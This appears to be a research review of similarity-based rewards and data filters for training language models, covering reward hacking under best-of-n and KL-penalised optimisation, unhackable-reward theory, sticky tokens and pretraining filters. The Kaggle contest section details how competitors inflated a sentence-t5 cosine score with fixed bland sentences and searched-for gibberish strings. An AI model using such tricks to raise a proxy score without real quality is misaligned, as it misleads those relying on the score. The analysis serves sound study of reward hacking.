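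Kwa and colleagues are mainly concerned with a policy trained with a penalty for straying from its starting point. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the new policy's outputs of log(new probability/old probability). Developers hope this penalty keeps the policy where the reward is reliable, but it may not if the reward is heavy-tailed. Suppose that, under the starting policy, the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³ for large x. A new policy that shifts one output in a thousand to rewards above 1,000 raises its mean reward by about 1, at a KL divergence of only 0.013. Shifting one output in a million to rewards above a million also gains about 1, at a divergence of 0.00003. The penalty can therefore shrink towards zero while the reward stays high and quality hardly changes.

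A cosine similarity reward rules this trick out. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so changing one output in a thousand can raise the mean reward by at most 0.002. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe in their KL setting.

However, the bound does not protect against lookalikes. A selector that keeps the top 5% uses only the order of the scores, so it would select the same lookalikes if every score in the table above were squeezed into the range from −1 to 1 without changing that order.

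Selection can also fail when errors have light tails, if the size of the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in a footnote. Quality follows the standard normal curve. For texts whose quality lies between −1 and 1, the score has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and for all other texts the score is exactly right. The score is unbiased at every level of quality, and its errors have light tails. Yet keeping the top 37% would give a mean quality of 0.74, while the top 14% would give 0.57 and the top 5% only 0.34. At high thresholds nearly all the selected texts are mediocre ones with a large positive error. (The footnote says mean quality approaches 0 at extreme thresholds. The limit should be 1, because the texts that pass are increasingly those at the top of the mediocre band. The conclusion still holds, since mean quality never exceeds 1, whereas with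 independent light-tailed error it would rise without limit.) An encoder that scores excellent and terrible texts consistently but middling ones erratically would have this problem, and checking that its errors average zero would not reveal it.

The available measurements suggest that this kind of dependence is the more likely danger. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, networks trained to score responses as people would. Most of the reward distributions looked roughly normal, though one, measured on random strings of tokens, was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in mean reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35, the same divergence as picking the best of about 1.7 million responses. Since other researchers had nonetheless recorded falling quality under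 optimization, Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are light-tailed but depend on quality. They did not test sentence encoders, and they could search only a tiny part of the possible strings.

### How many references

Some of the error in a similarity score comes from the reference set. Fifty examples are a sample of what the experts might have supplied, and a different fifty would give a somewhat different centroid.

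The size of this error follows from a short calculation. Let the references be independent draws from one source, as vectors of length 1, and let c be the average cosine between two of them. Each reference then equals the true centroid, whose squared length is c, plus a random deviation whose squared length averages 1 − c. Averaging n references leaves the true centroid in place and divides the squared deviation by n. The cosine between the sample centroid and the true one is therefore about

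√( c / (c + (1 − c)/n) )

For c = 0.5, this is 0.91 with 5 references, 0.98 with 25 and 0.99 with 50. A more varied reference set needs more examples. With c = 0.2, 5 references give only 0.75 and 50 give 0.96.

Two simplifying assumptions let us convert these figures into lost quality. If the candidates' embeddings spread equally in all directions, the cosine between the two centroids equals the correlation between their scores. If the sampling error is also unrelated to quality, it multiplies the correlation r from the Gaussian case by that cosine. Keeping the top 10% with r = 0.5 would then yield a mean quality of 0.80 with 5 references, 0.86 with 25, and 0.88 with unlimited references. Real embeddings spread less evenly, so the exact losses will differ, but sampling error looks like a minor problem for a centroid score beyond a few dozen references.

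That assumes the references are independent. Suppose that 50 references come from five experts, ten from each, and that two examples have an average cosine of 0.7 if they are by the same expert and 0.5 if they are by different experts. Counting all pairs of references, including each with itself, the squared length of the centroid is 0.02 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.7 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.546. Its cosine with the centroid for experts in general is √(0.5/0.546) ≈ 0.96, the same as for about 11 independent references. Adding more experts therefore helps much more than collecting more examples from the same five.

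Adding references does not remove a bias that all the experts share. If every expert writes in the same formal style, or if none of them thinks of geometry, more references only bring the centroid closer to the wrong point. For example, if the centroid of everything these experts would write has a cosine of 0.90 with the one the developer wants, the centroid of five references has a cosine of about 0.82 with that target, and the centroid of twenty-five has about 0.88. Adding more references will not raise it above 0.90. Even that may understate the harm, because a shared style is exactly what a lookalike can reproduce. Sampling error adds roughly ordinary noise, whereas a shared bias moves the top of the ranking towards a particular kind of text.

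Scoring by maximum similarity instead of the mean makes selection more sensitive to a single odd reference, such as an example with garbled formatting that an expert approved by mistake. In a set of 50, that reference has a weight of one fiftieth under the mean rule, but under the maximum rule it alone determines the score of every candidate closer to it than to any other reference. Texts similar to it can then displace other candidates from the selection.

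More references make this more likely. If 2% of expert-approved examples are odd, a set of 5 has a 10% chance of containing at least one, a set of 25 has a 40% chance, and a set of 50 has a 64% chance. But a larger set also covers more topics, which is the main argument for the maximum rule.

Noise in the cosines can also inflate the maximum. Suppose that each cosine has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. A candidate whose true cosine is 0.60 with all 50 references will have a maximum of about 0.71 on average, since the largest of 50 such errors averages 0.11. A candidate with a true cosine of 0.65 to one reference, and far from the rest, will average 0.65 and rank lower. In practice the errors for one candidate are probably correlated, which would shrink the effect.

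### How far to optimize

If quality rises and then falls as selection tightens, the developer would like to stop at the peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n responses and only the one with the highest proxy reward is kept. The same procedure can be applied to a pool of training data. Splitting the 100,000 pairs randomly into groups of 20 and keeping the highest-scoring pair from each group would give the 5,000 pairs needed.

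Their analysis replaces each proxy score by its rank u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Best-of-n then picks rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which concentrates near 1 as n grows. For a given n, the expected true reward depends only on how true reward varies with rank. In their toy example, true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which peaks at a rank of 0.92 and falls to zero at rank 1. With the peak scaled to 1, the expected true reward is 0.19 for a single random draw, rises to a maximum of 0.68 at 12 or 13 draws, and falls to 0.27 at 100.

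Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem under which only four courses are possible as n increases: true reward improves throughout, declines throughout, rises and then falls (which they call reward hacking), or falls and then rises (which they call reward grokking). It requires little more of the true reward than that it be bounded. This is too broad. Let the true reward be 1 for ranks from 0.5 to 0.9 and again for the top thousandth, and 0 elsewhere. The expected true reward under best-of-n is then

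0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ

which rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to about 0.05 at n = 45, and climbs back to 0.63 at n = 1,000. The proof applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with n. A narrower result does hold: if true reward as a function of rank rises and then falls just once, so does the expected true reward as a function of n. A pool with a single group of lookalikes at the top may well satisfy that condition, but a developer cannot take it for granted.

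The paper's remedy, HedgeTune, needs a sample of items with both proxy scores and a trustworthy measure of quality, such as ratings from a stronger, slower judge. It converts the proxy scores to ranks, weights each item by how likely best-of-n is to pick it, and solves for the n at which the weighted average of true quality stops rising. If that average changes direction more than once as n grows, HedgeTune may return the wrong n, so it is safer to compute the average at many values of n. A related method, soft best-of-n, picks among the n candidates at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. HedgeTune can set how steeply that probability rises with the score.

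Raising the threshold increases mean quality as long as the texts just above it are worse than the average of everything kept. In the lookalike pool, mean quality peaks when the top 20% is kept, which puts the threshold at a score of 0.90. Texts at that score have an expected quality of 0.45, the same as the selection as a whole. Two hundred pairs drawn at random from the pool would include only about two from the top 1%, so a developer who plans a strict threshold needs to rate extra pairs with the highest scores to estimate their quality.

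In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 generated summaries of a single post and reversed the proxy's ordering among the highest-scoring ones. When they reversed only the top 5%, a well-chosen soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more expected reward than plain best-of-n with about 50 or more samples. This is a controlled version of the lookalike example, and it shows that a fault in a small share of a pool can matter at moderate selection pressure.

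Another test used errors that arose on their own. Khalaf and colleagues treated one reward model as the truth and trained much smaller ones to imitate its preferences, using between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. They then applied best-of-n to 12,600 responses for each of 800 prompts. Hacking was more pronounced with wrong labels and more apparent with less training data. The paper's tentative explanation for the second finding is that a drop in true reward counts as hacking only if it follows a visible peak. A proxy trained on little data may produce a small early gain before the decline, while with more data the errors may show up at once and true reward falls from the start. If so, the second finding does not mean that more data makes the proxy safer.

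The finding also concerns data for training a reward model, so it applies only loosely to a frozen encoder, which is not trained on its references.

### Rewards that cannot be hacked

One could instead ask for a proxy that is safe at any selection pressure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. Write J₁(π) for the expected total of the true reward under policy π, and J₂(π) for that of the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two available policies π and π′ with

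J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

and unhackable otherwise. With an unhackable proxy, moving to a policy with a higher proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because switching from one set of rooms to another never raises the proxy reward while leaving fewer rooms clean. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

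Similarity rewards will almost never meet this standard. Suppose the developer wants to maximize the total quality of 5,000 selected pairs. If the score ranks even two pairs in the pool in the wrong order, it also misranks two selections that differ only in which of those pairs they contain, and the reward is hackable. A score that ranks every item correctly can still misrank selections. For example, suppose the policy chooses two of four items with qualities 10, 3, 2 and 1 and scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. The middle two have a higher total score than the first and last (1.5 versus 1.0) but a lower total quality (5 versus 11).

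The same four items show the limits of the definition. The two best items have the two highest scores, so a policy that fully maximizes this hackable reward makes the best possible choice. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The definition is also symmetric, so a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward counts against the proxy, even if no optimizer would ever find that policy. It also ignores the size of errors, so a misordering that barely lowers the true reward counts as much as a disastrous one.

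Within those limits they prove that if the policies include all those that choose their actions at random, with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant. The argument is simplest for policies that may choose at random, at the start, whether to follow the best policy or the worst. Suppose some policy π is truly as good as following the best policy 60% of the time and the worst otherwise, but the proxy rates it only as highly as following the best 40% of the time. The 50% mixture is then truly worse than π but has a higher proxy reward. To prevent such reversals, the two percentages must agree for every policy, which makes the rankings identical. The result also holds for the set of policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy.

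For a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues state that a useful unhackable proxy always exists, where useful means neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by also requiring that the policies' visit counts, meaning how often each policy is expected to take each action in each state, do not all lie on one line. For example, if there are only two policies and the true reward ranks one higher, a proxy can only give the same ranking, reverse it or rate them equally, so no useful unhackable proxy exists. A selector that picks a fixed set from a finite pool has a finite list of options, but the proof constructs its proxy by adjusting the true reward, which a developer who needs a proxy does not have. The theorem gives no reason to expect that cosine similarity to 50 examples is unhackable.

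Later work uses less demanding definitions. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and defines hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. For a data selector, the natural base policy is random selection. In the lookalike pool, keeping 10% would not count as hacking, because a mean quality of 0.34 is still better than random, but keeping 5% would. Under Khalaf and colleagues' definition, adapted to a threshold, hacking starts at 20%, where quality begins to fall. The choice of definition affects how one interprets an experiment, because a strict filter that beats random selection may still be well past its best setting. Only a comparison with looser filters can reveal that.

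## Tests of what sentence encoders measure

The lookalikes in the worked example were hypothetical. The number in a real pool depends on the encoder, because every encoder ignores some differences between texts and exaggerates others. These errors are easiest to see in the simplest kind of encoder, which gives each word a fixed vector and averages the vectors.

Suppose an expert's answer is "The Earth orbits the Sun". The candidate "The Sun orbits the Earth" is wrong, but it has the same words and therefore the same average word vector, so its cosine similarity to the expert's answer is exactly 1. "Our planet travels around its star" is correct, shares no words with the expert's answer, and scores lower.

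### Negation, changed facts and length

When a text's embedding is the sum of its word vectors, a single word has little effect on the embedding of a longer text. If every word vector has a length of 1 and any two different words have a cosine of 0.2, the sum for 100 different words has a length of √(100 + 9,900 × 0.2) ≈ 46. Inserting "not" rotates this sum by at most 1.3 degrees, and replacing one number with another rotates it by less than two degrees, so the cosine with the original stays above 0.999. A correct solution in 100 entirely different words would have a cosine of only about 0.96, so a copy of the expert's solution with the wrong final number would score higher.

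Under the same assumptions, longer candidates also score higher whatever they are about, because averaging over more words cancels what is particular to each word and leaves what they all have in common. For example, a candidate that shares no words with a 100-word reference has a cosine of 0.83 if it is 10 words long and 0.96 if it is 100 words long.

A neural encoder can do better because it processes the words together, so a "not" can change the vectors of the words around it, and word order makes a difference. The size of the improvement depends on the training pairs, including whether they contain contradictions as negatives, as Gao and colleagues' did. Some neural encoders still average their word-piece vectors at the last step, so their training has to counteract the effects just described.

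### Cosines without a fixed scale

For some models, training doesn't determine the cosine between two embeddings. For example, a search model might have separate vectors for queries and documents and learn only from their dot products. If two of its documents are at (1, 1) and (1, −1), their cosine is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of every document by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of every query by 10 leaves every dot product between a query and a document unchanged, so the model fits its training data equally well. But the two documents are now at (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine is 99/101 ≈ 0.98.

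An encoder doesn't have this freedom if it uses the same network for both texts and has cosine similarity in its loss. Most current sentence encoders are roughly of this kind. Vectors taken from inside a model trained on another task may still have this freedom.

Even where training determines the cosines, their typical size differs greatly between encoders. In *Sticking to the Mean*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) embedded each entry in an encoder's vocabulary as a separate text and averaged the cosines between all pairs. The average was 0.20 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and 0.83 for e5-small, two small and widely used encoders. A cosine of 0.8 would therefore be far above average for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 but slightly below average for e5-small, so a developer cannot reuse one encoder's similarity cutoff for another.

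### A contest scored by similarity

In 2024 the data science site Kaggle ran a contest that shows what happens when many people optimise a similarity score. In LLM Prompt Recovery, competitors received a text and a version of it rewritten by Gemma, a language model from Google, and had to guess the instruction that Gemma had been following. Roschild.Rui (2024), in *LLM Prompt Recovery 银牌方案总结*, a Chinese summary of a silver-medal entry, reproduces the rules. The organisers embedded each guess and the true instruction with the encoder sentence-t5-base, and computed

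score = cos(guess, truth)³

The competition's organizers cubed the cosine because the plain cosine scored wrong guesses too highly. Each entry's final score was its average over more than 1,300 hidden texts. Competitors could submit repeatedly and see their score on part of the hidden set.

Yüksel's *Adversarial inputs in embedding spaces* gives the scores of several guesses at the true instruction, "Convert this text into a sea shanty". The last column gives the cosine, which is the cube root of the score.

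| Guess | Score | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Transform this text into a sea shanty. | 0.971 | 0.990 |
| Convert this text into a shanty. | 0.901 | 0.966 |
| Convert this text into a song. | 0.638 | 0.861 |
| Make this text better. | 0.621 | 0.853 |
| Convert this text into song lyrics. | 0.609 | 0.848 |
| Convert this text into rap format. | 0.593 | 0.840 |

According to another competitor's notes, *Iteration 7. Pause and analysis* (2024), the encoder always scored rewordings above 0.70 if they kept the instruction's meaning. Below that level, the ranking is much less reliable. "Make this text better" scores about 0.005 higher in cosine similarity than "Convert this text into song lyrics", even though the first gets almost nothing right about the instruction and the second identifies the kind of task.

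Competitors soon found that they could do well without guessing. According to *Business Understanding*, from the same set of notes, submitting the original texts as guesses scored 0.38, while submitting "Improve the text to this." for every text scored 0.60. Many entries that used Mixtral, a large language model, to guess each instruction separately did worse. *Solution Summary* reports that its author scored 0.63 with a longer fixed sentence, which asked for an improved text with the same meaning and a different tone. *Silver Medal in Kaggle Competition* reports that its team scored 0.657, which was 0.059 below the top entry and implies a top score of about 0.716. In terms of cosine, the top entry among more than 2,000 competitors was only about 0.04 ahead of the longer fixed sentence.

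The centroid calculation from the previous section explains why vague guesses do so well. If unrelated instructions have an average cosine of c with one another, a text at their centre has a cosine of about √c with each. For c = 0.7, a specific but wrong guess averages 0.70 and a central one 0.84, or 0.34 and 0.59 after cubing. A competitor who can't tell what the instruction was does best to hedge with a central sentence, so this isn't really a fault in the encoder.

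The same effect is a problem for a data selector, however. If 50 references also have an average cosine of 0.7 with one another, an exact copy of one reference scores (1 + 49 × 0.7)/50 ≈ 0.71 under the mean rule, while a text at the centre of the references scores about 0.84. If the pool contains bland texts near that centre, the rule ranks them above the experts' own examples.

### Gains from added text

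Competitors also raised their scores by adding text to guesses they had already made. Appending "Improve the text to this." to Mixtral's guesses consistently raised the average from 0.61 to 0.63, according to *Iteration 7. Pause and analysis*. That gain is no larger than the uncertainty given in the notes for a single score, but appending the 0.63 sentence in the final entry also raised the score by 0.02, from 0.64 to 0.66 on the public part of the test and from 0.65 to 0.67 in the final ranking. Joining four guesses from one model instead of submitting one raised the model's score from 0.62 to 0.64. Roschild.Rui's team gained about 0.01 by deleting the full stops at the ends of guesses before combining them.

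The winners also appended gibberish to their guesses. 早野 (2024), in *LLM_Prompt_Recovery*, a set of Japanese slides by another competitor, reproduces their string. It begins with a few disconnected English words and ends with "lucrarea", Romanian for "the work", repeated several times. Adding it to a guess raised the score by up to 0.05. According to the slides, the winners had noticed that extra copies of sentence-t5's end-of-text marker raise its cosine similarities. The contest's scoring software didn't recognise the marker when it was typed as text, so the winners searched exhaustively for ordinary strings with nearly the same embedding.

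Yüksel, who finished 11th, reached a similar result with a different search. The program started from an empty string and tried every word piece in the encoder's vocabulary in the first position. It kept the one with the highest average similarity to a pool of instructions, then moved to the next position. After two passes over ten positions, or roughly 640,000 strings, it produced "Text this PieceICWLISHTION aslucrarea", which scored higher on average than any natural-language sentence Yüksel had found.

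How can gibberish bring a guess closer to the truth? 早野 suggests, as speculation, that joining two texts is a bit like averaging their embeddings, since sentence-t5-base averages its word-piece vectors at the end. For a guess g, an added string h and a true instruction t, all with embeddings of length 1, the average of g and h has the cosine

[cos(g, t) + cos(h, t)] / √(2 + 2 cos(g, h))

with t. Suppose the guess has a cosine of 0.85 with the truth, and the string has a cosine of 0.80 with both. The average then has a cosine of 1.65/1.90 ≈ 0.87, and the score rises from 0.61 to 0.66. The string is farther from the truth than the guess was, but the two miss in different directions, so their errors partly cancel. These numbers are only illustrative, though the gain is close to the one the winners reported.

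None of this was a controlled experiment, and the account of the winning method is second-hand. But a fixed string carries no information about any particular hidden instruction, so anything it adds to the score is reward hacking, and showing this doesn't require a separate measure of quality. The contest is therefore good evidence about policies that write or edit text. A selector that chooses from a fixed pool can benefit from such strings only if the pool already contains them.

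### Sticky tokens

Chen and colleagues took up "lucrarea" and looked for similar cases in other encoders. They call a token (a word piece from the encoder's vocabulary) sticky if adding copies of it pulls the similarity of any two texts towards a particular value. That value, u, is the average cosine between single tokens described above. Formally, token t is sticky if for all texts s₁ and s₂

|cos(s₁, s₂ with n copies of t) − u| ≤ ε

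whether the copies go at the beginning, at the end or in random positions. Chen and colleagues set n to 8 and chose the tolerance ε separately for each encoder.

Testing every token on every pair of texts would take too long, so the procedure has four steps. It first keeps only the pairs whose similarity starts below u. It then discards tokens that the software can't convert to text and back. Next, it tries each remaining token on five sampled pairs and gives it a score that rewards increases in similarity and penalises decreases. Finally, it checks whether the definition holds for each of the top 2% of tokens on every pair that was kept.

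Chen and colleagues found 868 sticky tokens in 40 encoders, between 2 and 103 per encoder. The number per encoder had no consistent relation to the size of the encoder or its vocabulary. About 7% of the tokens are special markers, such as those for the start or end of a text, and 22% contain characters outside the English alphabet. Others are ordinary English words like "carpet", "velvet" and "human".

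Chen and colleagues stress that these tokens raise low similarities and lower high ones. With sentence-t5-base, for example, adding "lucrarea" moved the similarity of sentence pairs to about 0.8 wherever it had started. The evidence that the tokens lower high similarities is thinner, because it comes only from plots for a handful of tokens and encoders. The sampling step and the final check use only pairs that start below u, so the procedure confirms that all 868 tokens raise low similarities but doesn't test whether they lower high ones.

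If the pull works in both directions, sticky tokens are of limited use for getting bad texts past a strict filter. For the encoder GTR-base, u is about 0.52. Suppose a filter keeps everything above 0.70. A bad text that starts at 0.30 and picks up enough sticky tokens rises to about 0.52 and still fails. A good text at 0.80 that picks up the same tokens, for example from leftover markup when someone copies it from a web page, falls to about 0.52 and is rejected. So in strict selection the main risk is rejecting good texts. The risk of hacking is greater for a policy that writes text and is rewarded for the average similarity of its outputs. If most of its outputs score below u, adding sticky tokens raises the average without improving the texts. By the averaging formula, a partial pull can also raise a guess that is already above u, as seems to have happened in the contest.

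The size of the effect of sticky tokens varies a lot between encoders and tests. Chen and colleagues inserted tokens into the texts of standard retrieval and clustering tests. On NFCorpus, a medical retrieval test, sticky tokens cut the score of sentence-t5-base from 28.6 to 13.7, while ordinary tokens left it at 28.5. Neither kind made any real difference to the NFCorpus score of UAE-Large-V1, a larger encoder. On one clustering test, ordinary tokens cut the score of UAE-Large-V1 from 51.7 to 40.5, while sticky tokens cut it only to 47.2. On average, sticky tokens lowered scores by only 2.2 points more than ordinary tokens did. The large drops come mainly from sentence-t5-base, the encoder that Kaggle's organisers chose.

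### Nearby embeddings and training behaviour

A selector doesn't need an encoder that understands everything about a text. It needs one that places texts of similar value for training close together. Sam and colleagues tested something near to this on the Pile, a large public collection of text from many sources. They grouped the texts into clusters by embedding, measured the loss of a partly trained language model of 1.7 billion parameters on each text, and calculated

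variance reduction = variance of the loss over all texts / average variance within clusters

Random clusters give a value of 1. At the main checkpoint the overall variance was 0.521, so a value of 2 would mean an average variance of about 0.26 within clusters.

The best embeddings by this measure came from a 200-million-parameter language model trained on the Pile itself. Gecko, a newer encoder built for retrieval, was generally no better than the older BERT and Universal Sentence Encoder, so improvements in retrieval did not carry over to predicting how a language model responds to a text. Sam and colleagues found that pairs from the same cluster had similar themes but very different content, such as accounts of two people in government from different countries and periods.

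Texts with similar loss don't necessarily have similar value, though. The loss measures how hard a text is for the model to predict, and a fluent wrong solution may be no harder to predict than a correct one. Sam and colleagues argue that if an encoder consistently groups texts with similar loss, those texts probably contribute similarly to the model. That seems reasonable for broad differences between kinds of text but doubtful for differences in correctness.

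The encoders were good at detecting broad differences between texts. Most clusters consisted largely of texts from a single source, even though no encoder had received information about sources. A developer who wants mathematics from a general collection of web text needs this ability. The contest showed that encoders are also good at recognising paraphrases. But once every candidate is a mathematical solution, topic no longer separates good from bad, and an encoder may well ignore the remaining differences.

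Sam and colleagues also used each kind of embedding to select training data. They divided the Pile into about 170 million tight clusters averaging five texts each and kept the text nearest the centre of each cluster, for a total of 200 billion tokens, about a fifth of the collection. They then trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on each selection and averaged its results over 23 tests and three training runs. Scores on one test, LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, varied far more than scores on the others, so the last column excludes it.

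| Selection | Average of 23 tests | Gain over random | Gain without LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.92 | – | – |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 52.85 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| BERT | 53.07 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Small language model, averaged token vectors | 53.13 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Gecko | 53.30 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Small language model, final layer | 53.83 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

All five embeddings beat random selection. Their ranking depends partly on LAMBADA, where Gecko scored 40 and random selection scored 21. Without that test, the three off-the-shelf encoders are level, and averaging token vectors does slightly better than any of them. Averaging ignores word order, so "The Earth orbits the Sun" and "The Sun orbits the Earth" get the same embedding. The method's success suggests that word order matters little for this kind of selection.

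Such a crude measure was enough because the selection method keeps one text from each tight cluster, so the encoder only has to detect near-repeats. A similarity reward has to rank candidates by quality, even though they may all be some distance from every reference. In the contest, sentence-t5-base put "Make this text better" ahead of "Convert this text into song lyrics" at such distances.

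## Experiments that filter pretraining text by resemblance to a trusted corpus

The most reliable way to learn whether an encoder's errors matter is to train models on the texts it selects. The largest such experiments concern pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Most of that text comes from the web and much of it is junk, so developers often keep only the pages that resemble a corpus they trust.

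### How the filter works

The usual filter is the embedding classifier from the first section, trained to tell trusted documents from a sample of web documents. The developer keeps the highest-scoring web documents and trains a model on them. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues test such filters in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2026), the revised version of *The Data-Quality Illusion*. They use RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens, and encode documents with a version of Sentence-BERT. Their trusted sets include ARC-Easy (school science questions) and openwebmath (mathematical web pages).

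A small example shows how far this ranking can depart from plain cosine similarity. If trusted and web embeddings scatter equally in all directions around their own centres, the best linear classifier ranks a text by the dot product of its embedding with

trusted centroid − web centroid

Suppose the trusted centroid is (0.8, 0.6) and the web centroid is (0.8, 0). Their difference is (0, 0.6), so the classifier ignores the first coordinate, which is the same in both centroids. A text at (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of 1 with the trusted centroid, and a text at (0, 1) has a cosine of 0.6. The classifier still ranks the second text higher, scoring it 0.60 against 0.36 for the first.

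The trusted sets are also much larger than the reference set in the opening case, and the model is trained from scratch, so it needs varied text to learn the language. A model that already knows the language may lose less when a filter narrows its data. These experiments are therefore better evidence that stricter filtering by resemblance can backfire than of how strict a filter has to be before it does.

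### Task performance under stricter filtering

When OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020, it filtered web text with a classifier of this kind and discarded about 98.7% of the documents. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested whether stricter filtering produces better models. Gao trained a fastText classifier, which averages word vectors, to distinguish OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. As in OpenAI's method, the threshold was partly random, so some low-scoring documents were kept.

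Gao made six training sets with filters that discarded 41%, 64%, 76%, 83%, 88% and 93% of documents. Each filter processed enough raw text to produce 40 gigabytes, so the stricter filters did not produce smaller training sets. Gao then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on these sets and evaluated them on 13 tests.

Average accuracy rose and then fell as the filter tightened. Several tests were too noisy to show a trend, but most of the others showed the same rise and fall, with peaks at different levels of filtering. On almost every test, the strictest filter was not the best. The error bars reflect only the limited number of test questions. Because every test was run on the same few models, one unlucky training run could lower many scores at once, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

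Gao blamed the regressional form of Goodhart's law, but that explanation isn't enough by itself, because ordinary noise in the score shouldn't make quality fall. Gao's more detailed account, which is closer to the lookalike example, is that strict filtering leaves documents that share superficial features with the trusted text but aren't better. The filter may also remove whole kinds of useful text that are rare in OpenWebText2.

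To check for this, Gao trained another classifier to tell books from OpenWebText and ran it on the filtered sets. The share of book-like text stayed about level until the filter was discarding some 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. If the original filter favoured good writing in general, that share should have risen as the junk disappeared. Text resembling abstracts of medical papers began to disappear even earlier. After the share of book-like text started falling, the filter had to discard roughly another 20% of all documents before scores dropped on LAMBADA, a test drawn from books. The missing text is therefore probably only part of the reason the models got worse.

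### Better test scores from text less like the trusted corpus

Gao measured only how models did on tests, while Nait Saada and colleagues also measured how well their models predicted the trusted text. If a filter works by making the training data more like the trusted corpus, a stricter filter should make a model better at predicting that corpus. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models of 350 million parameters on web text filtered to different degrees, always keeping enough text that no model had to train on the same text twice.

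Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally improved as the filter tightened, although it dipped at the strictest setting when the mathematical pages were the trusted set. But the loss on the trusted text fell and then rose for every trusted set except ARC-Easy itself. When the trusted set was OpenOrca (3 million instructions with answers) or KnowledgePile (a million documents on knowledge-heavy subjects), the strictest filters produced models that predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on unfiltered web pages.

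To see how this can happen, suppose the trusted corpus and the web consist of four kinds of text, and the classifier ranks each kind by its share of the trusted corpus divided by its share of the web.

| Kind of text | Share of trusted corpus | Share of web | Ratio | Share after keeping top 81% | Share after keeping top 11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0% | 19% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary prose | 50% | 70% | 0.7 | 86% | 0% |
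| Explanations | 40% | 10% | 4 | 12% | 91% |
| Exam questions | 10% | 1% | 10 | 1% | 9% |

Keeping 81% of the web removes only the spam and leaves text that is closer to the trusted corpus than the raw web was. Keeping 11% also removes all the ordinary prose, which makes up half of the trusted corpus. A model trained on that selection would predict ordinary prose poorly but might do very well on school science.

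Nait Saada and colleagues found the same pattern in KnowledgePile. They split its documents into tenths by classifier score. As the filter on the web text tightened, the models' loss fell steadily on the top tenth but rose sharply on the bottom tenth. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on either the top tenth or an equal number of tokens from all of KnowledgePile. Only the top tenth raised accuracy on ARC-Easy. The filter had in effect discarded the part of the trusted corpus least useful for the test.

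They also tried CRISP, which imitates the trusted corpus as a whole. It sorts web documents into clusters and samples from each cluster in proportion to that cluster's share of the trusted corpus. In the table above, it would aim for 50% ordinary prose, 40% explanations and 10% exam questions. With OpenOrca as the trusted set, CRISP's models predicted OpenOrca better than the classifier's models did, but were less accurate on the test. With ARC-Easy as the trusted set, the better imitation also gave the higher accuracy. Closer resemblance to a small expert set is therefore a sensible aim if the experts supply examples of the exact task that the model will perform, but it may not be if they supply examples of good writing in general.

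Nait Saada and colleagues used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web and treated this as an enlarged trusted set. They then filtered the web again, with the enlarged set as the reference, and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, against 50.1% for one trained directly on the 20%. They use this result to claim that filtered web text can beat the trusted text itself, even when there is plenty of both. But the enlarged set was itself loosely filtered web text, so the experiment shows that a strict filter beat a loose one, not that filtered web pages are better than text written by experts.

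They also tested whether the classifier's score measures quality. They call dataset A better conditioned than dataset B if a model trained on A predicts B at least as well as a model trained on B does. When they damaged text by shuffling the words in some documents, less damaged sets were mostly better conditioned than more damaged ones, as expected. Sets ranked by the classifier showed no such order. Models trained on documents with middling scores even predicted the top 5% better than models trained on the top 5% did, possibly because the middling documents were more varied.

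Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filters are useful mainly for removing bad text, and they advise against selecting a tiny "golden" subset. Their results only partly support this advice. For most of the trusted sets, accuracy on ARC-Easy kept improving under strict filtering, so a developer who wanted only a high score on such a test would have done well to filter strictly.

### Length and social background

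A classifier trained to distinguish a trusted corpus from web text can use any feature that separates them, even one unrelated to quality. Nait Saada and colleagues found that their classifier trained on OpenOrca, whose texts are shorter than most web documents, gave higher scores to short documents, while the one trained on KnowledgePile did not.

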